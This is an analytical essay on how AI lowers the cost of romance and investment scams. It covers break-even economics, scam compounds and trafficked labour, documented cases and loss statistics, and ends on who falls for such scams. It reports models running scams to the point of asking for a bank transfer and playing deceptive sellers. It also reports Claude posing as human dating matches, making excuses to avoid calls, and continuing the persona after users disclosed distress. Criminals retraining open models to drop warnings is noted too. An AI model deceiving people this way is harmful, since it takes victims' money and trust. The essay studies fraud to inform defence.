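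Suppose a scam takes $5,000 from each victim. If each conversation costs $200, the fraudster makes money only when more than 4% of targets pay, but at $20 per conversation that threshold falls to 0.4%. The $5,000 is hypothetical but realistic. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) puts the average individual loss to romance scams in Australia at over A$8,500, somewhat more than US$5,000.

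The same formula gives the smallest loss that makes a target worthwhile. The last column of the table assumes that one target in 100 pays.

| Cost of a conversation | Share of targets who must pay, if each loses $5,000 | Loss needed per victim, if 1% pay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4% | $20,000 |
| $20 | 0.4% | $2,000 |
| $2 | 0.04% | $200 |
| $0.20 | 0.004% | $20 |

When conversations cost less, a fraudster has less reason to be selective about targets. Scams run by human workers have to be even more selective than the formula suggests, because a worker will drop someone with a 5% chance of paying if the same hours could go to someone with a 10% chance. An operator who uses agents can run another copy and pursue both.

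Automation also makes smaller sums worth taking. The free-furniture scam that Squire tested brings in only $35 or $70 at a time. The 1,200 test conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each, including the cost of simulating the buyers. At that price, one $35 payment covers about 2,300 conversations. The true cost would be higher, because the test left out the marketplace and payment accounts that a real seller needs.

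Machine translation makes languages with few speakers more attractive to scammers. A scam compound that wanted to defraud people in Kyrgyz once had to find workers who wrote it, and would need many victims to justify the effort. A translation model removes most of that fixed cost. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a trafficked worker from southern India whose targets in a single month came from at least 17 countries and included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. A human worker with a translation tool gets most of this saving without an AI agent.

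### Why scam emails looked absurd

Fraudsters who emailed strangers about stolen fortunes used to say they were in Nigeria, although Nigerian scams were well known. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, a 2012 Microsoft Research paper, argued that the implausible story saved them work by putting off people who would probably never pay. Sending the emails cost almost nothing. The largest cost, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, was dealing with people who replied but later realised what was going on and dropped out without paying.

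Herley treats choosing targets as a classification problem, like medical testing. True positives are people who would eventually pay, and false positives are people who take up the fraudster's time but pay nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how much false positives matter. Suppose a fraudster can send a million people either a believable message or an absurd one, and each victim loses $2,000.

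| | Believable message | Absurd message |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 200 |
| People who eventually pay | 80 | 40 |
| Money taken | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Result if each conversation costs $20 | $40,000 loss | $76,000 profit |
| Result if each conversation costs $0.20 | $158,000 profit | $79,960 profit |

When a conversation costs $20, only the absurd message is profitable, even though it loses half of the possible victims. The believable message becomes more profitable than the absurd one when the cost falls below about $8, and at 20 cents it earns about twice as much.

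Herley also shows that when potential victims are a smaller share of the population, the fraction of them that a fraudster can profitably attack falls dramatically. The fraudster has to be more selective to limit false positives, and so misses more of the few people who would have paid. Cheaper conversation has the opposite effect, making it profitable to target populations in which hardly anyone would pay.

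If this is right, people can rely less on scams looking ridiculous. The wrong-number texts that open many romance-baiting scams are already perfectly believable.

Sceptics would still be a problem for a fraudster, because they report accounts. Some people also reply to scammers to waste their time and gather information about them. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes an arms race in which defenders use AI agents to pose as victims and scammers use AI to screen them out. Wasting the time of an agent that costs pennies achieves little, but a convincing decoy may learn which bank account the scammer uses to collect money.

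### The cost of an agent working alone

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimates what a romance scam costs when an agent runs it without human help. The researchers built a synthetic online environment with a dating site, a social network and a webmail service. The targets were synthetic profiles programmed to comply. The scam counted as complete when an agent emailed a target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details.

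The researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each at the scam, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 attempts that reached a bank-transfer request came from open models, which anyone can download and run. The most advanced closed models generally stopped earlier, and Francis and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety features. Very small models couldn't run the scam on their own. Moderately sized open models could, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with scam-centre labour.

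The 11% success rate is an average that includes many models that never succeeded. Each model made ten attempts, so at least three must have produced the 21 successes, and a criminal would use only the models that work. Successful attempts cost about 20 cents each in model use, and the average attempt cost about 30 cents. Even an operator who paid for all 190 attempts would have spent only about $2.70 per successful attempt. If each victim lost $5,000, the scam would break even if one in about 1,800 successful attempts led to a payment.

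The study measured c, the cost of the conversation, but could not measure p, the chance that a target pays, because its targets had no choice. Real people would also take longer. If a romance lasted 60 days and each day cost as much as one average attempt, the model would cost $18 per target. That is 60 times the cost of an average attempt, but still below the $20 at which 0.4% of targets must pay for the scam to break even. Conversation would therefore still cost little even if the study's estimate were far too low.

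The saving of more than 90% may not carry over to an existing scam centre. If everyone in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped cost the same, automating the conversations for free would cut staff costs by at most 87%, the share of staff who did the talking. The saving would probably be smaller, because the remaining managers, launderers and technicians are likely to cost more per person than the staff replaced. A saving of over 90% is more plausible for a small operator whose agent does nearly everything.

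The finding about safeguards also seems to conflict with Squire's marketplace experiment, in which advanced closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 played the seller in every conversation. Differences between the two tasks probably explain most of the conflict. A delivery fee can be honest, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an agent that courts someone on a dating site and then emails them bank details. Francis and colleagues also didn't try to trick the models into complying, so their result applies to a criminal who asks plainly.

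In both studies, open models were easier to use for fraud. The five models that played Squire's seller as written, with almost no safety behaviour, were all open. Open models can have safeguards, and Meta's Muse broke off to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. But a criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own computers has no account that can be suspended, and can retrain the model to stop giving warnings.

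### When trafficked labour is cheaper

Scam centre insiders gave the opposite account of costs. In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, they told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. Both accounts can be true because they compare different things at different times.

The insiders were talking about commercial models, whose providers charge for every word the models read and write. Well over a year later, *Cheap Date?* found savings with open models. Some insiders also said they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Several of the open models that cooperated in the marketplace test are Chinese, but a syndicate that ran one on its own machines would not have to send its conversations to the developer. If managers know this, the fear of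 surveillance should matter less now.

Trafficked workers are also very cheap for their captors. Compounds charge workers inflated prices for basic amenities to keep them in debt, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". Once a syndicate has built the dormitories and paid the guards, each extra conversation by a captive worker costs it very little.

Whether an AI agent is cheaper than a captive worker can depend on how many conversations the worker handles. Suppose a captive worker costs a syndicate $600 a month. Each conversation then costs $20 a month if the worker keeps 30 going, or $6 if the worker keeps 100 going. An agent that costs 30 cents a day per conversation comes to $9 a month, so it is cheaper than the worker with 30 conversations but more expensive than the one with 100. The $600 is a guess, but the example shows how AI tools can delay full automation by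 letting each worker handle more people, which makes forced labour cheaper per conversation.

For a newcomer without a compound, running an agent costs far less than building a compound, bribing local officials and transporting workers. Automation may therefore appeal first to small groups that could never have run a scam centre. If so, it would give the existing syndicates new competitors before it changed how they work.

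Syndicates have reasons other than cost to automate. Gressel and colleagues list easier expansion, better results and less exposure to police raids. Automation also makes it less likely that someone will leave with evidence, as the worker from southern India did when he smuggled out records showing he had targeted some 50,000 people in a month.

### What remains scarce

As talking to victims becomes cheaper, criminals will want more of everything else they need to run a scam, and whatever is hardest to get will limit how far the fraud can grow.

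Accounts are the first obstacle. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that buying an identity to set up dating and social media profiles often costs $70 to $100. That adds at most $1 per target if a profile reaches 100 people before the platform removes it, but $14 to $20, many times the cost of the model, if it reaches only five. Accounts therefore limit growth only where platforms remove them quickly. Aged accounts, with years of posts and contacts, are scarcer because nobody can create that history in a week, although agents could keep thousands of new accounts active until they look old.

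Some scam operators own the platform they use. Anthropic reported on fake dating apps where more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

Phone numbers are a weaker limit. Criminals can get around checks by running phone farms, large collections of phones under one operator's control. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to running one. The company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but criminals can buy numbers, so a shortage is more likely to raise the cost of a scam than to stop it.

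Live video calls used to be a good way to test whether a persona was real, but they no longer do much to limit a scam's growth. Brief face-swapped calls were already routine among the insiders interviewed in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* reported that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman had admitted to a dating-app scheme that used AI-driven video on victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria. A face-swapped call still takes up the time of the person making it, so an operation running thousands of text conversations can't offer every target a long call.

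Laundering is a stronger limit, at least for money that passes through banks. Criminals commonly move it through the accounts of mules, people recruited to receive and pass on funds, often without understanding what they are doing. Each account can take only so many suspicious payments before the bank closes it. This limits scams that take small sums most, because taking $50 from each of 1,000 victims can lead to 1,000 complaints, while taking $50,000 from one victim leads to one at most. Agents could help recruit mules, since scammers find many of them through job offers and romances.

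Cryptocurrency makes laundering much less of a limit on scams. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. With that much capacity, laundering probably won't limit romance-baiting scams soon unless governments and exchanges make it harder.

The number of skilled closers is the most likely limit on large thefts in the near future. Insiders said that syndicates leave extraction to senior staff because a mistake at that stage wastes weeks of work. Closers improvise, respond immediately when victims resist, and manage the fake platform. If agents produced ten times as many trusting victims, some would drift away while waiting for a closer. The infrastructure is no obstacle, since one trafficked worker heard that a replica investment site cost little more than $200.

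How long closers remain scarce depends on whether syndicates will trust agents to make the final request for money. AI has already outperformed professional fundraisers at raising charitable donations, but asking for $20 for children is very different from persuading a frightened man to send his last $50,000. An operator could also use agents for small thefts and reserve closers for wealthy victims. The shortage would then limit the largest losses but not the number of victims.

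Victims' attention is the only item on this list that automation cannot produce. A lonely person can keep up only a few intense correspondences, and every new operator competes for the same time. People who receive ten friendly messages a day from strangers will also ignore more of them, which lowers p for every fraudster. A single operator may never notice this limit, but it caps the total amount of fraud by direct approach at some unknown level. Fraud that spreads by referral is less affected, because people keep listening to their friends.

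### Whether automation would free the workers

United Nations investigators, whom Squire cites, estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. If agents can do that work, the criminals might stop trafficking people for it. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) called this a "glimmer of hope". The argument is serious because these workers face violence and confinement, and ending their captivity would be a great good even if the fraud continued.

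So far, syndicates have used AI alongside forced labour, not in place of it. The worker from southern India used software built on American AI models while supervisors carrying electric batons walked among the desks. "Everyone is a robot there," he told Kinetz. When a tool lets one captive handle three times as many targets, each captive earns the syndicate more. This gives the syndicate a stronger reason to traffic people, until it runs out of accounts, closers or willing targets.

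Automation would reduce trafficking only once an agent cost less than a captive worker using the same tools, or once compounds became too risky to run. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to push syndicates towards automation by raising that risk. Raids could therefore both free workers and speed up the use of agents.

Even then, the workers already inside the compounds might not go home. A syndicate could demand a ransom for them, sell them to another group or give them work that agents do badly, such as appearing on video calls. Cheaper agents would also create more fraud victims if they reached people whom the compounds now ignore. Police and aid groups can free workers without waiting for the syndicates to find them unprofitable, so the hope of less trafficking is a poor reason to tolerate automated scams.

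## AI-assisted scams found in practice

Documented cases range from scams that people run with a model's help to dating apps where a model runs most of the profiles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that an operation in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports often link to scam compounds, used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatters", with flights, meals and work permits included. The operation was still recruiting people to chat in 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if it had handed its conversations over to AI agents.

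### People still do most of the talking

The Poipet operation ran several scams at once, using fake investments, romances, online gambling and threats from supposed police officers. Its workers used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and make pictures of forged documents. Others in the operation used it to manage the workforce, including keeping records of workers' debts, wage deductions and disciplinary fines. Some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts after an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm the losses.

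The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had described much the same arrangement a year or more earlier. All 34 who were asked about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT, while fewer than 35% reported even small trials of automation. The researchers found their interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample. Still, their unanimous answers make it very likely that ChatGPT was a common tool in the region's compounds.

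Scam operations had already simplified their conversations a great deal before workers began using ChatGPT. A Malaysian trafficking victim said the workers had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste". Their training covered how to provide "emotional value" and drew on a personality test. Another survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, which suited the role because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

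Scripts and standard training let the compounds put people to work quickly, even those with no similar experience. The trust-building stage may therefore depend less on skilled labour than the argument for AI-driven growth assumes. ChatGPT helped most clearly by making the same methods usable in more languages, including Arabic, Cantonese, Portuguese and Italian.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them had added AI to methods they already used, and most of their requests were for fairly simple tasks such as translation. But OpenAI can observe only the use of its own models, so its reports would miss scammers who run an open model on their own computers. In Francis and colleagues' tests, only open models carried a romance scam through to the request for a bank transfer, so AI companies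 may be least able to observe the most automated operations.

AI also helps scammers defraud the same people twice, with offers to recover lost money like the one Simon received. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that specialised in such offers and posed as at least six law firms. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. It also produced fake bar association membership cards, and confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from asking others for help.

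### A chatbot as receptionist

A Cambodian operation that OpenAI named Date Bait advertised a high-end dating and escort service on social media to Indonesian men interested in luxuries such as golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot that handled part of the conversation. It posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

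On Telegram, some of the replies to the man came from workers using ChatGPT and others were automated. The scammers invited him to join a dating platform, which displayed a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on prizes and completed "missions". A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete missions of his own. As in other task scams, each mission cost more than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid as much as he could.

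The chatbot handled the men least likely to pay. Workers spent effort only on men who had already clicked on an advertisement, answered the receptionist's questions and moved to another app. As in the compounds, people still did the persuading when large sums were involved, although a model wrote many of their messages.

OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and the scammers' own inputs suggested that it was taking in thousands of dollars a day. If it took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim would have lost $500. The scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from one victim. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200.

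These sums are far smaller than what Simon and Alice Lin lost. That fits the prediction that automation makes smaller thefts worthwhile, but the sums may be smaller only because incomes in Indonesia are much lower than in the United States. The figures for how much the scammers took are also uncertain, because they come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. This included status reports on their victims, and workers may exaggerate in reports to their supervisors.

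OpenAI believes that targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded to Date Bait. The chatbot may not have been what made the scam successful in finding victims, and a more charming one would have been little use without the advertisements.

### Dating apps where most matches were AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of over 20 dating apps, which it calls GTG-15001. A studio based in China built the apps with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

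Claude produced nearly 170,000 messages a day. A person sending one message a minute for 12 hours would send 720, so matching that output would take about 234 people working every day. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people working on contact and trust-building.

The messages average about 94 for each of the 25,000 users over the two weeks, or fewer than seven a day. Some users probably left after a few messages, while others may have written at length to several personas. The total is impressive as automation, but it doesn't measure how many users became attached to a persona.

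The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Even these people chose their replies from three suggested by another AI model. They mainly provided a face and an account that a suspicious user could check. A user who had enjoyed a real video call with one match would also have had less reason to doubt the next one.

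When a user asked one of Claude's personas for a call or a photo, it made an excuse. The apps showed fake likes and visitors, played pre-recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Although this was the most automated of these operations, it still needed people for the tests that a text-only agent fails.

The studio charged users for the conversations themselves. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought in-app coins to continue. Anthropic does not describe any fake investments or invented emergencies.

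An investment scammer gains most from a few large transfers and then disappears, whereas a studio that sells coins gains by keeping people talking. Shortages of skilled closers and money mules are most likely to limit large thefts, but they hardly affect the studio. It doesn't need a closer to persuade a frightened customer to make one last payment, and it has less need for mules because customers pay through ordinary payment companies, as they would for a game.

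Selling coins also hides the fraud from its victims, who receive the messages they paid for and may never learn that an AI wrote them. Victims of a fake investment discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money and can't.

GTG-15001 still counts as trust-based fraud, because people paid willingly after the studio deceived them about who they were talking to. But it is weak evidence that people's trust can be exploited. Honest dating apps also charge people to contact strangers, so many users would have bought coins before they trusted anyone in particular.

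Anthropic documents the deception in detail but says little about the damage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, points out that Anthropic gave no figure for users' losses, did not publish their ages, and did not say whether anyone had gone to the police. The clearest sign of harm is that users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but kept writing as the invented person.

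The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying for it or believed the persona was human. The fraud was in what the studio told its customers, since a legal companion app can send much the same messages to a lonely person who knows they come from a machine.

Anthropic writes that its report covers the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical cases. The report also mentions a smaller, related case from 2025, a Telegram bot that generated dating messages for other scammers to use. Two cases from one company's records are not enough to estimate how common this kind of business is.

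### Investment groups with invented members

Date Bait's stream of congratulations crudely imitated a community. In early 2026 the security company Check Point described a much more elaborate imitation, which it compared to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that everyone around him is an actor.

The scam used the name OPCOPRO and began in October 2025. Many targets received a text message that impersonated a well-known financial firm and promised returns of more than 70%. A link took them to a WhatsApp group of about 90 members, who chatted in Hebrew. Two supposed experts posted market commentary, while other members asked helpful questions, reported profits and never disagreed. Some also privately encouraged the target.

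This went on for weeks before anyone mentioned money. The experts then offered access to a trading app, which the target could download from Apple's or Google's official store. The app asked for a deposit and a photo of an identity document. It contained no trading system, and the operators could make it display any balance.

The private messages were especially clever because they seemed to let people check the group's claims with someone who had nothing to sell. Anyone who asked three members for their opinion would have received three favourable answers from the same operator.

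Check Point has good evidence that the members were fake. Their phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet calling services, and their pictures had no history online. The group also celebrated a trade at a price the share did not reach that day.

The evidence that AI agents ran the conversation is weaker, because Check Point saw the group only from outside. Check Point cites stray Arabic and English words in Hebrew sentences, messages without typing mistakes, and instant replies. But the stray words and the lack of typing mistakes could equally come from a script that people wrote in another language and put through a translation model.

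OpenAI had found a staged group chat a few months earlier. Scammers invited one of its investigators to a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One played the expert, and the others played investors with different levels of confidence and experience. Because the scammers had used ChatGPT, OpenAI could see that they had prepared the entire conversation in advance and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

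OPCOPRO's experts answered questions, and its members wrote to targets one at a time. A fixed script can make a group look busy but can't answer an awkward question, so the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of scripts, models and human staff. The case shows that a target can spend weeks in a group with no real members, but not that agents could run such a group without human staff.

Some fake investment clubs use AI mainly in their sales pitch. The SEC's *Gateway to Investment Scams* describes four clubs that allegedly defrauded investors through WhatsApp groups. Each club had a "professor" who commented on the markets and an "assistant" who dealt with members, and members posted screenshots of supposedly successful trades. The clubs claimed that AI produced their trading tips, and some advertisements for them used deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals.

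The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 1,600 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about investment clubs, with $160 million in losses, an average of about $100,000 per complaint. The report doesn't give the number of these clubs that used AI.

Check Point also does not say how many people OPCOPRO defrauded or how much they lost, and its report promotes the company's own phone security product. But OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, states in an AI-written summary that the scam led to significant financial losses.

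### What the loss figures count

In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that contained information related to AI. The table gives the figures for investment scams, for romance and similar scams, and for internet crime as a whole. The percentages are shares of all complaints or losses of the same type.

| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average AI-related loss | Average loss in other complaints |
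|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 (6.0%) | $632 million (7.3%) | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 (2.7%) | $19 million (2.0%) | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All internet crime | 22,364 (2.2%) | $893 million (4.3%) | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Investment scams, which cause unusually large losses with or without AI, make up 71% of the AI-related losses, so the last row doesn't show that AI doubles what victims lose. The average AI-related loss is about a quarter higher than the average for other complaints within investment scams, and about a quarter lower within romance scams. Reporting habits could explain either difference. For example, someone who has lost a lot of money may look into the scam more thoroughly and write a more detailed complaint.

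The romance figure includes more than $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. Everything else in the category accounts for about $14 million.

A complaint can mention AI even though the scammer didn't use it. OPCOPRO and the clubs in the SEC's case both told investors that AI chose their trades. A victim's complaint about a fake AI trading system would contain AI-related information even if a person had typed every message. Some unknown part of the $632 million may therefore come from scams that advertised AI but did not use it.

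Victims probably fail to mention AI they never suspected more often than they report AI that wasn't used. When scam workers use ChatGPT only to polish their messages, victims have little to notice.

The FBI compares total investment losses of more than $8 billion with $632 million in AI-related ones, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap would be the same if victims always recognised AI and most scammers didn't use it.

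The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud, cryptocurrency losses and all online crime are each about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to all three. A multiplier can allow for victims who never complain, but it can't correct the FBI's figure for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved, or who mention AI only because the scammer advertised it.

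Graphika, a company that studies deceptive activity on social networks, examines romance scams directly rather than relying on what victims noticed. Its *Looking for Love on All the Wrong Pages*, published in 2025, found hundreds of accounts engaged in unoriginal deception that basic checks quickly exposed, and identified little use of generative AI. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026), however, reports that by March 2026 the company was increasingly seeing scammers use AI-generated pictures and text to create detailed personas.

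The newer investigation traced AI-made images and videos of supposed dating candidates to 26 dating sites, some aimed at older people, wealthy singles or particular ethnic groups. People who registered risked losing both their fees and control of sensitive personal information. Like GTG-15001, these sites sold access to invented matches.

Graphika's change of view is good evidence that fake profiles have improved. It is weaker evidence about conversations, because investigators can check public pictures for signs of AI but usually can't read private messages. Graphika also doesn't report how many scams did and didn't use AI in each year, and different investigations may have found different kinds of scammer.

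Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would include many that would have happened anyway. The Poipet operation could have run most of its schemes with older translation software, though more slowly. Measuring how much fraud AI has caused would require estimating how much there would have been without it.

The FBI's totals for all internet crime show how hard it is to measure AI's effect on losses. Reported losses more than doubled in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and almost all of that rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have driven the earlier rise, so growth might have slowed much more without AI. But the recent increase alone is not evidence that AI caused it.

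Potential victims use the same models. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevented more fraud than it assisted, because one scammer can send a translated message to hundreds of people, and some people who ask about a suspicious text would have ignored it anyway.

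Leaked records from scam centres could help show whether language models increase the money scammers take. If files like those that contained Emily's conversations covered the months before and after workers received a model, researchers could compare how much each worker brought in. They would still have to separate the model's effect from changes in staff, targets and methods. The comparison would also leave out small operators who could never have run a scam without AI and so have no earlier records.

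## Who falls for these scams

In a poll that Mendoza and colleagues report, 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or information. The 58 victims the reporters interviewed were between 32 and 90 years old and had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. They included doctors, IT professionals and academics with advanced degrees.

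Susceptibility is the chance that a given person, in a given situation, pays when a scammer approaches them in a given way. It is the p in the fraudster's break-even formula, p × L > c, and it can change quickly even if the person changes little. Simon had been married for 43 years before he met Emily, and he might not have replied to the same message two years earlier. A grieving man who writes to a stranger every evening may still hang up on a caller who offers to repair his computer.

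A person's traits, their situation and the scammer's approach multiply one another's effects. Suppose grief makes a widower three times as likely to pay someone he met online, and a persona who has also lost a spouse doubles that chance. He is then six times as likely to pay. If he never opens messages from strangers, neither his grief nor the persona has any effect.

### Targeted, engaged, paid, reported

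Published figures on victims measure at least four different things: whether a scammer approached someone, whether the person engaged, whether they paid and whether they reported it. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher et al., 2019) surveyed about 1,400 North Americans who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Roughly half did not engage with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost no money, and 23% lost money. So more than half of those who engaged lost nothing, at least among people who report scams.

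An example with invented numbers shows how misleading it can be to judge susceptibility from reports alone.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Approached by a scammer | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Engage | 500 | 300 |
| Pay | 100 | 75 |
| Report it to their bank | 50 | 30 |
| Average loss | £1,000 | £9,000 |
| Total reported losses | £50,000 | £270,000 |

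In this example, the younger group files more reports, but the older group loses over five times as much money. Older people are also more likely to pay when a scammer approaches them: 1.5% do, compared with 1% of younger people. Younger people report more cases only because scammers approach them twice as often and they are slightly more likely to tell the bank.

Surveys also mix different measures. AARP found that 41% of Americans aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49. But the survey counted stolen personal information as well as stolen money, and older respondents have had many more years in which to become victims.

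### Age and the size of losses

After adjusting for population, Americans aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud in 2025, according to FTC figures cited in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026). These figures do not support the idea that older people are easier to deceive in general. The difference between the age groups varies widely by type of scam. Older people were 48% more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a romance scam and 324% more likely to report losing it to fake technical support, but they were less likely to report a loss from online shopping fraud.

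About 74% of the fraud reports from older people involved no loss. They may resist more scams, but they may also be more willing to report failed attempts. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, gives the example of online shopping fraud, which older people report more often even though they lose money to it less often.

The 14% difference is also uncertain because people who report fraud don't have to give their age. Only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included one, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). If 50% of younger victims and 43% of older victims had stated their age, the true rates of reported loss would be equal. The figures are consistent with older people being somewhat less likely than younger people to lose money, or about as likely.

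Older people report larger losses, and this difference is much harder to explain away. The median reported loss was about $900 for people aged 60 and over and $2,000 for those aged 80 and over. For people in their twenties it was $305, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*. About 123,000 older people reported losing just over $3 billion in total, an average of roughly $25,000 each. The 6% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 70% of that total.

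Wealth probably explains much of why older victims lose more. A scammer can take only what a victim owns or can borrow, and Novak points out that Americans aged about 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth. A 25-year-old who hands over everything may lose $3,000, while an equally trusting 80-year-old may lose a house, so the larger loss isn't evidence that the older victim was more gullible.

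British bank data show a similar split, with a recent surge among the young. Lloyds Banking Group customers reported 24% more romance scams in the year to August 2026 than in the previous 12 months, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. Reports rose by 59% among victims aged 18 to 24 and by 39% among those aged 25 to 34. Victims over 65 still lost 55% of the money, and those aged 75 to 84 lost the most on average, at £9,051.

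Lloyds customers reported 24% more romance scams, but the average loss across all ages fell by 20% to £4,078, so the total amount lost stayed about the same (1.24 × 0.80 = 0.99). This would happen if scammers had added many young victims with little money, but also if victims had become more willing to report small losses.

By a rough estimate, over-65s made up at least a quarter of all cases, since they accounted for 55% of the money lost and no age group lost more than £9,051 on average. That is about their share of the British adult population, so romance fraud has not become mainly a young person's problem, despite the surge among young people.

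A 59% rise can also be a small number of people if few young customers reported romance scams before. The pattern of growth also changes from year to year. A year earlier, Lloyds had announced a 52% rise among victims over 55, according to The Independent's *The romance scam signs to look out for*. At TSB, another British bank, over-55s made up 58% of cases and people aged 25 to 34 made up 16%, the same share as the over-75s.

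In British police data, men made more reports of romance fraud but women lost more money, according to Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*.

### Experiments with older people

Experiments don't rely on victims to report fraud, because the researchers know whom they approached. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 members of a long-running study of ageing by post, email and telephone. The participants were about 86 years old on average.

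About 69% did not engage, 15% engaged but voiced suspicion, and 16% engaged without voicing any. Those who engaged but voiced suspicion had the best cognition and financial literacy of the three groups, while those who engaged without voicing any knew the least about scams.

A study that counted every reply as a failure would have classed some of the most capable participants as vulnerable. The 69% may also include people who were out or never open their post, which protects them as well as caution does, but only until someone reaches them at the right moment. The experiment had no younger comparison group, and its fake officials relied on authority. The same people might respond differently to a persona who chats with them about gardening for six weeks.

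In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by AI models to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link in one. That is a high rate for a message that costs almost nothing to send. The result doesn't establish that older people are unusually vulnerable to AI, and clicking on a link is a much smaller step than transferring savings to a friend.

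### Loneliness, grief and cognitive decline

It is hard to show that loneliness causes people to become fraud victims, even though lonely people seem like obvious targets for a false friend. In a national survey of 4,400 older Americans, 14% of those who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives had experienced fraud in the previous five years, compared with 4.1% of everyone else (Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, 2013, *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?*).

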